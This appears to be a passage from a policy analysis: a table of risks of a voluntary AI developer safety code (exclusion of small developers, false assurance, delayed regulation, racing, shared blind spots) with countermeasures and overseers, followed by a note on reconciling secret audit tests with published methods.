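| Shutting out smaller developers | Audit fees can't exceed a fixed share of a developer's training costs, and larger members cover the rest. Small developers have seats on the committee that reviews the tests. | The office that assigns auditors, which publishes pass rates for members and outsiders |
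| False assurance | Each certificate lists the dangers that nobody tested for. The code expires after two years unless a review finds that members have changed what they do. | Reviewers whom the members didn't choose |
| Delay of law | Members promise not to lobby against a law that contains the code's own requirements. | Journalists and campaigners, using lobbying records |
| Safety gains spent on speed | The code fixes the hours of auditing for each model, so better tools lead to more tests. The auditor sees how the company divides its computing power. | The external auditor |
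| Handing the lead to careless developers | Duties that cost members months start only when named rivals have joined. The coalition reviews the holdouts' position every six months. | Outside experts with access to members' data |
| Shared blind spots | Each auditor adds secret tests to the common ones. A neutral body warns all developers, including holdouts, about any serious flaw within days. | The office that assigns auditors |

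Secret tests conflict with the earlier advice to publish test methods, which protects small developers from arbitrary treatment. The coalition can publish the method and the pass mark in advance, keep the individual tasks secret while auditors use them, and release them once it has replaced them. A developer that failed could then check whether the test was fair.
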